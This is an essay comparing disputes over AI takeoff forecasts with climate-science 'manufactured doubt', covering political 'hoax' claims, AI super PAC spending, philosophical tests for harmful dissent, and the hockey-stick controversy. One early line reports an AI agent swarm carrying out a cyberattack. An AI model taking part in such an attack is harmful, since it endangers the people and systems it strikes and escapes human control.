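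Sacks's financial interests are less clear than an oil executive's. *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he became an adviser. Venture capital firms still do well when start-ups do, and Sacks expected start-ups to benefit. None of this affects whether his argument was sound.

### From a wrong forecast to a "hoax"

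On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its successors and a cyberattack that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out in July. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Two days later President Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He later suggested that the people asking for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax as well.

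Trump's allies had already cast doubt on the warnings. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming election and with competition from open-source AI. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had set off the latest calls for reform. He was milder in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, where he said, "I think this is becoming a panic."

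Readers could check Sacks's 2025 post against what AIs were doing. The 2026 accusations are about the motives of the people giving the warnings, so they would stay the same whether AI progress doubled or stopped. They are much closer to the attacks on climate scientists than anything titotal or Moss wrote about time horizons.

Trump's one good question was when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. One possible answer is that established companies like rules that new competitors can't afford. Another is that Amodei and Altman mean what they say. The question is a problem for his own theory of a hoax, because people who invent a hoax usually expect to gain from it.

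### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on politics, mainly through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One of two rival networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committees backed by OpenAI figures and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also aim to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. The other network, Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

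The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among the other largest donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives these figures and puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. On the other side, Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that it didn't use the money for elections.

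According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to call the result a victory for light regulation. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

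After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

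This is far more money than the oil industry's 1998 plan asked for, but that plan depended on making people doubt the science. Leading the Future supports candidates who will vote for light regulation. Those candidates don't need an opinion about the shape of METR's curve, and the committee can succeed even if every voter believes that AI is improving very fast.

### Is anyone paying the critics?

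No public evidence shows that an AI company, investor or super PAC has paid anyone to criticise a timeline or takeoff model. There is also no AI equivalent of the Energy Department's 2025 climate report. The only documented payments for criticism of *AI 2027* came from its forecasters, who rewarded titotal and Peter Johnson. Some of the most detailed criticism of METR's time horizons came from METR's own staff.

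The lack of evidence isn't conclusive. Many of the tobacco memos stayed private for decades, and AI companies haven't faced comparable lawsuits over their political work. Some of the political money is hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to The Intercept's analysis of election filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. A watchdog alleges this broke the disclosure rules. But nobody has given a reason to think any of this money reached people who study AI forecasts.

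Baum's point about unpaid sceptics applies well to November 2025, when Gary Marcus and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan both seized on Kokotajlo's later dates. Opponents of regulation could use Marcus's criticism, or the revised dates themselves, without paying anyone. That is a reason to be careful about how one uses criticism, but not to dismiss Marcus, because who uses his arguments doesn't affect whether they are sound.

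### The charge that forecasts are marketing

Marcus makes the opposite accusation. He wrote that texts like *AI 2027* are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they can raise "astoundingly large amounts of money" if people think AGI is close. He added that help from outside groups distracts from the flaws in the companies' own stories.

The companies do have this interest, because investors will pay more for a company that may soon automate most office work than for one that sells a useful coding tool. But Marcus doesn't show that any company asked for the scenario or paid for it. His claim is about the scenario's effect, and "marketing" suggests an intention that he hasn't demonstrated. The forecasters have since called for a pause or a marked slowing of frontier development, which the companies' investors would presumably not want.

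Todd's comparison found that the heads of AI companies were only moderately too optimistic, while most other groups underestimated progress. If company forecasts were mainly sales talk, they should be much too optimistic. The companies have also passed up chances to exaggerate. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, and in October Google reported no significant acceleration. Executives probably do some selling when they talk about AI, but that doesn't explain these statements.

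Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues instead in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies talk about the end of civilisation so that politicians will neglect discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. Kayser-Bril contrasts this with tobacco companies, which minimised the danger of their product and asked for more research. Lennard (2026) makes the same charge in the title of *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

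Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Elon Musk and several other executives asked for a pause in the development of language models in March 2023, but none of them paused. Government documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the executives' warning and praising voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

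This sequence fits the theory, but it also fits others. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and those releases would be enough to change what officials worried about. A company may also want everyone to stop but refuse to stop alone, because its rivals would overtake it. Kayser-Bril suggests that the executives probably saw how powerful the story was and used it, but offers no document to show it. By contrast, historians of the tobacco industry can name the hotel where executives met and quote the memos that followed.

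Kayser-Bril notes that not even the nuclear industry advertised its own catastrophic risk, and takes this as a sign of how new the tactic is. The same fact is at least as good a sign that some AI executives are sincere. When Amodei and Altman called for slower development in September 2026, stocks slipped on the prospect of fewer chips and data centres, which also suggests sincerity. A sincere warning can still draw attention away from present harms. This version of the charge is easier to defend, and people can investigate it by looking at which laws passed and which didn't, without guessing at anyone's motives.

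Kayser-Bril does give one example of the old strategy in the technology industry. At a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. So technology companies will call for more research when the alleged harm is already happening and might cost them money in court, and they could do the same over AI.

### The charge against safety funders

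In November 2025 Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the claim to researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt calculates that a few donors have given more than $1 billion for work on catastrophic AI risk. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. The others include Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted over the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

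The field does get money from a small number of funders, and it is fair to ask how much of its agreement is due to them. If the same few people pay for most of the research on a danger, researchers who think the danger is small may find it harder to get grants. Weiss-Blatt calls the result a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one.

But the billion dollars covers publicity as well as efforts to study or reduce the risk. Some of Open Philanthropy's money went to technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson said the foundation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and expects great benefits from AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement behind much of this funding, said hundreds of groups can use similar language without coordinating.

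As evidence that the money worked, Sacks cites a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. That comparison can't support his claim, because the two countries differ in many ways besides how much Moskovitz has spent in them. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which the donors' groups talk about much less. If the campaign had created the distrust, the public would probably share the campaign's main fear.

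Sacks and his critics both find a group that benefits from a belief and conclude that the group created it. Neither side has evidence like Exxon's internal forecasts or the Energy Department's emails, which let outsiders compare what people said in private with what they said in public.

### Why AI differs from oil

Belief in global warming threatened oil companies' sales, and no part of their business did better when people took climate models seriously. Exxon's executives therefore disputed a danger that the company's own scientists had forecast. By contrast, some of the most dramatic public forecasts about AI come from AI companies, and most of the groups involved could gain whether people believe takeoff models or doubt them.

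| Group | Possible gain if people expect rapid progress | Possible gain if people doubt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies | Investment, customers and staff | Less pressure for regulation |
| Chipmakers | More orders | Less pressure to slow down |
| Safety groups and forecasters | Donations and influence | Little |
| Well-known sceptics | Little | Readers and a reputation for good judgment |
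| A government opposed to regulation | A reason to race against China | A reason not to write rules |

These are only incentives, and people often act against them. But they help to explain why the AI industry hasn't copied the oil industry's attack on models. A company that persuaded everyone that METR's trend was about to level off would escape some regulation but scare away its investors. It would lose less by agreeing that progress is fast and then arguing that the danger is exaggerated, or that regulation would let China take the lead. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, calls the risks overblown but has no reason to call progress slow.

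In a 2025 post, Sacks described a "Goldilocks" situation in which AI is improving quickly enough to justify the investment and smoothly enough to need no new rules. This may be the most profitable belief about AI. A takeoff model undermines it more than an ordinary forecast of progress does, because it implies that smooth improvement may suddenly speed up. If someone starts paying for doubt about AI, they are therefore more likely to target takeoff than the time-horizon trend.

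Interests can also be mixed within a single company. Altman wrote in September 2026 that competition should not justify recklessness, while Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the largest donors to a network that opposes strict regulation. This loosely resembles the gap between Exxon's scientists and its executives, but Brockman's donations are public, and two leaders of a company may honestly disagree. A closer parallel would be a company that privately measured a rapid takeoff while telling the public that nothing unusual was happening. Outsiders would find that hard to detect, because the companies hold the best data on how fast their research is speeding up.

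### The label "AI denial"

Trump had put AI risk and climate change in the same category, and critics soon used the comparison against him. In *AI's Meet-Cute With Climate Denial*, written for a climate news site, Gearino (2026) linked the two "hoax" claims. Comparisons between AI risk sceptics and people who deny science are older. In a 2021 preprint, *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed objections to concern about AI and drew parallels with other kinds of scientific scepticism. He defined AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk".

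One early reader objected that Yampolskiy's appeal to a consensus among AI safety researchers suffered from selection bias, since people who didn't think AI safety was important would rarely have gone into the field. The reader also thought it inconsistent of Yampolskiy to define denial as disagreement with a majority while dismissing the majority of AI researchers. When sceptics pointed out that most AI researchers weren't worried, he replied that the majority's opinion was irrelevant, since 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it did.

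The objection is right, and takeoff models lack even that kind of consensus. Researchers who agree that AI could be dangerous disagree by decades about when, and forecasters have moved their own dates by years in both directions. "Denial" suggests a refusal to accept a settled answer. The word also encourages people to explain why sceptics are wrong before showing that they are, and Yampolskiy's preprint ends with suggestions for reducing scepticism among AI researchers.

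Trump's claim is different because "hoax" means people are inventing the danger. One can reject that claim without any consensus on timelines, since Amodei, Altman and many researchers with nothing to sell could all be sincere but mistaken about AI.

Some people worried about AI now use "capability denial" for a narrower belief, that AI can't do things it already does. "Denial" fits this belief better than it fits doubt about a takeoff, because anyone can test what AI does now. It is already wrong to say that AI can't write working software, but people who doubt a takeoff in 2027 may turn out to be right. Capability denial seems to come mostly from people who dislike AI, and they often treat claims about its abilities as advertising for AI companies. Those companies have little reason to fund it, because it would drive away customers, whereas climate denial protected oil companies' sales.

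## How to tell scrutiny from manufactured doubt

Words such as "denial", "hoax" and "marketing" imply motives, which outsiders can rarely check. Philosophers of science have therefore looked for tests that can be applied to criticism without knowing the critic's motives. These tests leave many of the AI cases unsettled, partly because AI forecasting has few agreed standards. Two old disputes about the temperature record suggest simpler questions.

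### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that data never single out one theory, because scientists need background assumptions to connect the two. Some of those assumptions have no evidence behind them, and the only check on them is criticism from people who don't share them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) lists Longino's conditions for a community in which such criticism works:

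- Members have places where they can criticise one another's work.
- The community responds, so that its beliefs change over time in light of the criticism.
- The standards for judging an argument are public.
- Everyone starts with some claim to be worth hearing, but people can lose equal standing by ignoring criticism.

AI forecasting does fairly well on the first two. The AI Futures Project pays for criticism, and it fixed the errors that titotal found. The field does badly on the third because it has no agreed rules on whether forecasters must run a backcast before publishing, or how many of their parameters can be guesses. Critics and forecasters therefore argue about the rules as well as the model.

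These conditions are more useful for judging a community than a single critic. Applying them to a critic requires someone to decide whether the critic is ignoring an answer or honestly finds it unconvincing, and when others may stop replying. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, cites this as a particular weakness when a company is manufacturing doubt, because the company can always raise another objection.

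### When dissent does harm

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, start from the damage criticism can do to research. Scientists may have to keep answering objections they have already answered, and some may become afraid to state their conclusions plainly.

The two philosophers don't think a critic should be condemned just for being motivated by money or by a desire for a particular result. They discuss the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that offered $10,000 for work contradicting the IPCC. Scientists often hope for a particular result, and plenty of good research comes from people who want fame or money. A critic who cared only about such things would be a problem, but outsiders can hardly ever prove that a critic has no other motive.

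They propose four conditions instead. Rejecting a hypothesis does harm if all of them hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The critic's research violates established standards in the field.
3. The research protects producers from the cost of a false alarm at the expense of the public, who would suffer if the danger were real.
4. Those two risks fall largely on different people.

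Research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, illustrates the second condition. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked them to health harms, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although experts advise using animals that respond to it. A reader can object to that choice without knowing the researchers' motives.

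The second condition is also the one that can't be applied to AI, because takeoff modellers have no established rules to break, unlike toxicologists, who have rules about choosing rats. The conditions cover only research, so they don't apply to David Sacks's post about "Doomer narratives".

*On epistemically detrimental dissent* proposes a simpler account, in which the harm comes from skewed research combined with effective publicity, and hidden agendas only make that combination more likely. This fits the 2025 Energy Department report better than a theory about the five researchers' motives, because officials chose a one-sided group and then used the government's reach to publicize its work.

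### Why the tests misfire

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, also philosophers, think that any such test will silence some useful critics. Furman, reviewing their 2018 book *The Fight against Doubt*, gives the example of a rule against financial interests. It would exclude Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC with investments in alternative energy. Tests of good faith or credentials have similar problems.

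Critics raise two objections to Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. One is that the third condition misses people who deny that HIV causes AIDS and people who doubt childhood vaccines, because those claims hurt drug companies instead of protecting them. Biddle and Leuschner can reply that they never promised to catch every case, but a test that misses two of the best-known ones isn't much help. It would be even less help with AI, where the same company can gain both when people believe takeoff models and when they doubt them. The other objection is that opponents often disagree about whether someone has broken a standard, as when one group thinks a pattern in the data is a signal and the other thinks it is noise.

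De Melo-Martín and Intemann argued in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* that targeting dissent is "both misguided and dangerous". They would rather build public trust in mainstream scientists, since bad criticism does little damage when people have that trust. Thabo Mbeki, then South Africa's president, distrusted mainstream scientists on AIDS because he suspected them of racism, and he turned to fringe researchers. Furman puts the avoidable deaths at 330,000.

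This argument is a good one for medicine, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI forecasting. Takeoff modellers don't yet have a record comparable to the recovered patients doctors can point to, and it would be odd to ask the public to trust them before they have one.

Nash replies in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* that leaving bad dissent alone can also be dangerous, so targeting it will sometimes be the best option. Miller tries to repair the test by counting dissent as inappropriate if it comes from an illegitimate political process, if it would spread the risks of error unfairly, or if the critic sets the standard of evidence outside a reasonable range.

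People in a political dispute rarely agree on what is fair or legitimate, so the last of these is the easiest to use. Miller's example is an industry researcher who fed genetically modified corn to ladybirds. After eight days, almost all had died. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe. Christopher Monckton's search for the longest "pause" in global warming is a milder case of the same fault.

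### Seepage into science

Scientists can also be influenced by criticism they know is wrong. Stephan Lewandowsky, Naomi Oreskes and three colleagues call this "seepage" in *Seepage* (2015). In a summary on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky describes three ways it could happen. Scientists accused of alarmism may play down a danger to avoid fitting the stereotype. Because a few opponents get so much attention, scientists may think they are in a minority. And people in general underestimate how much persuasion affects them.

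The main evidence is the reaction to the "pause". Climate scientists wrote many papers and filled special journal issues about a modest slowdown in warming, but had paid much less attention to earlier periods of unusually fast warming. Many of them also adopted the word "pause", although warming had not stopped.

This shows a difference in attention, but it doesn't establish the cause. Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office criticised the argument at length, while Andrew Dessler said it struck a chord, according to *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*. A slowdown that most models had not reproduced was worth studying anyway, and Lewandowsky accepts that the research taught scientists more about natural variation. Scientists have since studied the record heat of 2023 closely, so they may simply be drawn to surprises. The point about vocabulary is stronger, because using "the pause"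 in a paper's title concedes too much by implying that warming had stopped.

### The hockey stick

In 1998 and 1999, Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes used tree rings and other natural records to estimate the temperature of the Northern Hemisphere back to 1400 and then to 1000. Their graph was fairly flat for centuries and then rose steeply in the twentieth century, like a hockey stick. The IPCC displayed it prominently in 2001.

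Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in the mining industry, and Ross McKitrick, later one of the Energy Department's five, tried to reproduce it. Their first paper, in 2003, used a faulty version of the data. Their checking still had some value, since Mann's group corrected its published list of data the following year, though it said its results were unaffected.

Their 2005 paper was better. Mann's group had condensed large sets of tree-ring records with principal component analysis, which finds patterns the records share and ranks them by how much of the variation they explain. Statisticians normally measure each record from its average over the whole period. Mann's group instead used the average for 1902–1980, which gives extra weight to records with unusual twentieth-century values.

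For a hypothetical record that equals 0 in every year from 1400 to 1901 and 1 in every year from 1902 to 1980, the squared distances from the full-period average add up to about 68. Measured from the 1902–1980 average, they add up to 502, so this hockey-stick-shaped record counts for more than seven times as much. When McIntyre and McKitrick fed the method random data with no real trend, the top-ranked pattern nearly always looked like a hockey stick.

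McIntyre and McKitrick were right about that, but wrong to conclude that it explained the graph. With the usual averaging, the hockey-stick pattern in the North American tree rings falls from first place to fourth, so they left it out by keeping only the first two. In 2007 Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann showed that keeping enough patterns, or skipping this step, gives nearly the same temperature history. Wahl and Ammann thought the early fifteenth century should be made warmer by 0.05–0.10°C at most.

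A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in 2006 at the request of Congressman Sherwood Boehlert. It agreed that the averaging was a mistake and advised against it, but found that it had little effect on the final result. The committee also advised researchers to avoid the strip-bark pines that McIntyre and McKitrick had objected to, and thought that published reconstructions understated their uncertainty. It had high confidence that recent decades were the warmest in 400 years and less confidence about the centuries before that. It considered the claim about the past thousand years plausible, but had even less confidence in Mann's statements about the 1990s and 1998.

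Biddle and Leuschner use McIntyre and McKitrick's work as their main example of research that breaks scientific standards, because the two critics had discarded a real signal as noise. They report that the committee vindicated Mann's group, but leave out that it had accepted the criticism of the averaging. Mann's group had also departed from normal practice. Biddle and Leuschner's example therefore supports de Melo-Martín and Intemann's warning that a test can lead people to dismiss the correct part of a criticism along with the rest.

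Politicians used the work for much more than it could support. Senator James Inhofe cited the 2003 paper against a bill to limit emissions. In a 2005 letter, Congressman Joe Barton demanded that Mann disclose his funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann later wrote that the letter forced him to get legal help. Evidence for greenhouse warming comes from physics and thermometers as well as tree rings, so the case for limiting emissions would have held even if the whole graph had been wrong.

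### Berkeley Earth

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had publicly supported the criticism of the hockey stick. He later wrote that problems in earlier studies had made him doubt whether global warming existed. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to rebuild the land temperature record from thermometer readings.

Contrarians had complained that cities were distorting the record, that many weather stations were badly sited, that scientists used too few of them, and that people adjusted the readings by hand. Muller's team used more than 36,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups had used, and an automatic method for handling stations that had moved or changed instruments. The team also compared rural stations with the full set. Part of the team's funding came from a foundation run by Charles Koch, whose company refines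 oil.

The team found that land had warmed by about 0.9°C between the 1950s and the 2000s, which closely matched the existing records. The funding had not determined this result, and Muller accepted it, calling himself "a converted skeptic" in 2012.

In March 2011, Anthony Watts, who founded Watts Up With That? and had led a campaign to document badly sited stations, promised to accept whatever the project found, even if it proved him wrong. When the results came out in October, he rejected them, objecting that the team had released its papers before peer review and had analysed 60 years of data where his own study used 30. The second objection was specific enough to investigate, but Watts had attached neither condition to his promise.

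Muller went further in 2012 and said humans had caused almost all of the warming, mainly because the rise in carbon dioxide matched the temperature curve better than the alternatives did. Judith Curry, who had been on the original team, thought this analysis far too simple. She had a point about the method, because matching curves is weak evidence of a cause, in climate science as much as in AI forecasting. Scientists had better evidence for the human role from other sources. So Muller's conversion adds a lot of confidence in the temperature record but much less in the claim that humans caused the warming.

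### Five working questions

These cases suggest questions that readers can ask without deciding whether a critic is sincere.

- Is the objection specific enough to check? Anyone could rerun McIntyre and McKitrick's test on random data. Nobody can do that with the claim that models are "unproven".
- Does the critic correct mistakes? An honest critic will make some, especially when working through someone else's code.
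- Does the critic hold rival views to the same standard? If guessed parameters discredit a forecast of takeoff in 2027, they also discredit a confident forecast of no takeoff.
- Does the objection change when the model does? A critic who repeats a complaint after the modeller has fixed the fault probably wasn't much interested in the fault.
- What action does the critic draw from it? An error in a tree-ring graph is a reason to correct the graph, but it is a poor reason to abandon limits on emissions.

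The table applies them to five of the criticisms covered so far.

| Criticism | Checkable? | Corrects mistakes? | Same standard for rivals? | Changes with the model? | Action drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| titotal on *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Make plans that survive being wrong about AI |
| Ge and colleagues' sigmoid | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | Don't rely on exponential forecasts |
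| Christy's graph | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Don't base policy on the models |
| Energy Department report | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly | Officials used it to repeal emissions limits |
| Sacks on takeoff | Partly | No sign of it | No | No | Avoid new limits on AI |

Titotal's criticism is the best example of scrutiny. When the forecasters gave new arguments for their superexponential curve, titotal raised a new objection and admitted to being less sure of it. The objection was that, at the curve's extreme, AI would go from thousand-year tasks to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks, too little time for a company to add much data or computing power. Titotal also waited for Lifland to explain the revised model before judging it.

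Ge and colleagues get a "no" for their unfair comparison of errors, but they disclosed it themselves, so it isn't evidence of bad faith.

Christy's answers are the most mixed. He left the error bars off his graph, but he also corrected his satellite record. He has repeated his objection to the models, which is a bad sign only if someone has answered it, and when he tested the newest models, they still had the fault he had criticized.

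The Energy Department report is hard to grade as a whole, because its sections vary in quality, and the last column describes what officials did with the report. Sacks made one checkable claim, about the close race between companies, but later focused on the motives of the people giving the warnings.

The questions are just as useful for judging the people who defend a model. Pielke quotes Dessler calling the Energy Department report a "rats' nest of bad arguments" that raised no interesting questions. That is too sweeping, since Dessler's group accepted that models and observations differ on how much the atmosphere warms at different heights. Pielke also complains that the group ignored research of his that the report had cited accurately, though he has an obvious interest in that point.

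Tone doesn't show whether criticism is scrutiny or manufactured doubt. Some of *AI 2027*'s defenders objected to the word "bad" in titotal's title because they saw it as an attack on the forecasters' standing. Other people pointed out that *AI 2027* had sought attention with a gripping story and a large publicity campaign. Both sides were trying to influence opinion of the forecast, but that doesn't show whether the code had a bug.

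### Does a critic owe a better model?

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered titotal partly by saying that their timeline forecast was, unfortunately, still the best in the world, and they challenged others to do better. They added that criticism was helpful even without a replacement forecast. Titotal declined to produce one.

A critic can be right about an error without offering a better model. The formula for AI's help with research was wrong whether or not titotal had a date in mind. McIntyre and McKitrick also didn't offer a temperature history of their own, but they were right about the averaging.

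The best available model can still be no better than guessing, so climate scientists compare a forecast's error with the error of predicting no change. For AI, the obvious comparison is a simple extrapolation of METR's trend, which has far fewer numbers to guess and lets a reader see exactly what it leaves out. A complicated model needs to predict better than that extrapolation before its extra parts deserve much trust.

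The timeline model also had little competition, and one of the forecasters estimated that it had taken about 5% as much effort as the scenario. It could be the best model available and still be quite easy to improve.

If a model is the best one available, that is a better reason to publish it than to believe the date it predicts, because the weight that date deserves depends on how accurate it is likely to be.

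Titotal's refusal can also do harm, because people who hear only "nobody knows" may carry on as before, which amounts to betting on slow progress. The essay did give a range of dates, though, and four of its six curves reached Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder before 2030. Anyone who takes that range seriously has to treat an early date as possible. A critic can reasonably decline to name a year, but not while telling people to plan as if it were far away.

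By rebuilding the temperature record, Muller settled more of the argument about thermometers than years of complaints had. Neither side of the AI takeoff debate can do the same yet, because there is no record of a takeoff to rebuild.

### Is uncertainty a reason to wait?

Climate contrarians and opponents of AI regulation have argued that governments shouldn't act while forecasts are so uncertain. Lewandowsky replies that greater uncertainty about the climate should make people worry more. A simple calculation shows when that is true.

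Suppose that damage rises with the square of warming, as economists often assume. A certain 3°C then causes 3² = 9 units of damage. An even chance of 2°C or 4°C has the same average warming, but the average damage is

(2² + 4²) / 2 = 10

The extra damage at 4°C is larger than the saving at 2°C. In general,

average damage = (average warming)² + variance

where the variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. More spread means more expected damage, so uncertainty alone is a reason to do more.

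Wider uncertainty raises expected damage only if damage rises more than proportionally with warming and the average forecast stays the same. If damage rose in direct proportion to warming, the spread would make no difference. An even chance of 1°C or 3°C gives only 5 units of expected damage, because the average has fallen to 2°C. A contrarian who wants less action therefore needs evidence that warming will be lower, not just evidence that scientists are unsure.

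Waiting can make sense if people will soon learn something useful and the delay does little harm. Delaying action on climate change does serious harm, because much of the carbon dioxide added in the meantime stays in the air for centuries.

The calculation has to change for AI because the uncertain quantity is a date. Suppose a government needs four years to prepare for an AI that can do its own research, and the harm depends on how many years of preparation remain when the AI arrives.

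| Forecast of arrival | Average shortfall in preparation |
| --- | --- |
| Certainly in 5 years | None |
| Even chance of 2 years or 8 years | 1 year |
| Certainly in 2 years | 2 years |

Someone who had expected AI in five years should worry more after adopting the view in the middle row, because there is now a real chance of being caught unprepared, even though the average date is unchanged. Someone who had been sure it would arrive in two years should worry less. Most criticism of *AI 2027* has the second effect, so it weakens the case for emergency measures but leaves a good case for starting to prepare.

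The square law doesn't carry over to AI. Nobody has measured how its harm depends on when it arrives, and an early arrival could also bring benefits, such as faster medical research. The tradeoff in waiting is also different. AI forecasters learn quickly, as their response to METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. A government might therefore learn a great deal from a short delay, but if a takeoff has already begun, the delay might also use up most of the time left to act.

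Titotal's advice to choose plans that work under many outcomes helps with some decisions. Requiring companies to report how much AI speeds up their research would be useful whether takeoff comes in 2027 or 2047, and would cost little if the early date is wrong. Other choices don't allow a compromise. A person who expects takeoff in two years might go straight into state politics, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade becoming an expert, and doing half of each could be worse than either. A long pause in AI development has the same problem on a much larger scale. It would be very expensive if takeoff is decades away, but could come too late if people wait until they are sure.
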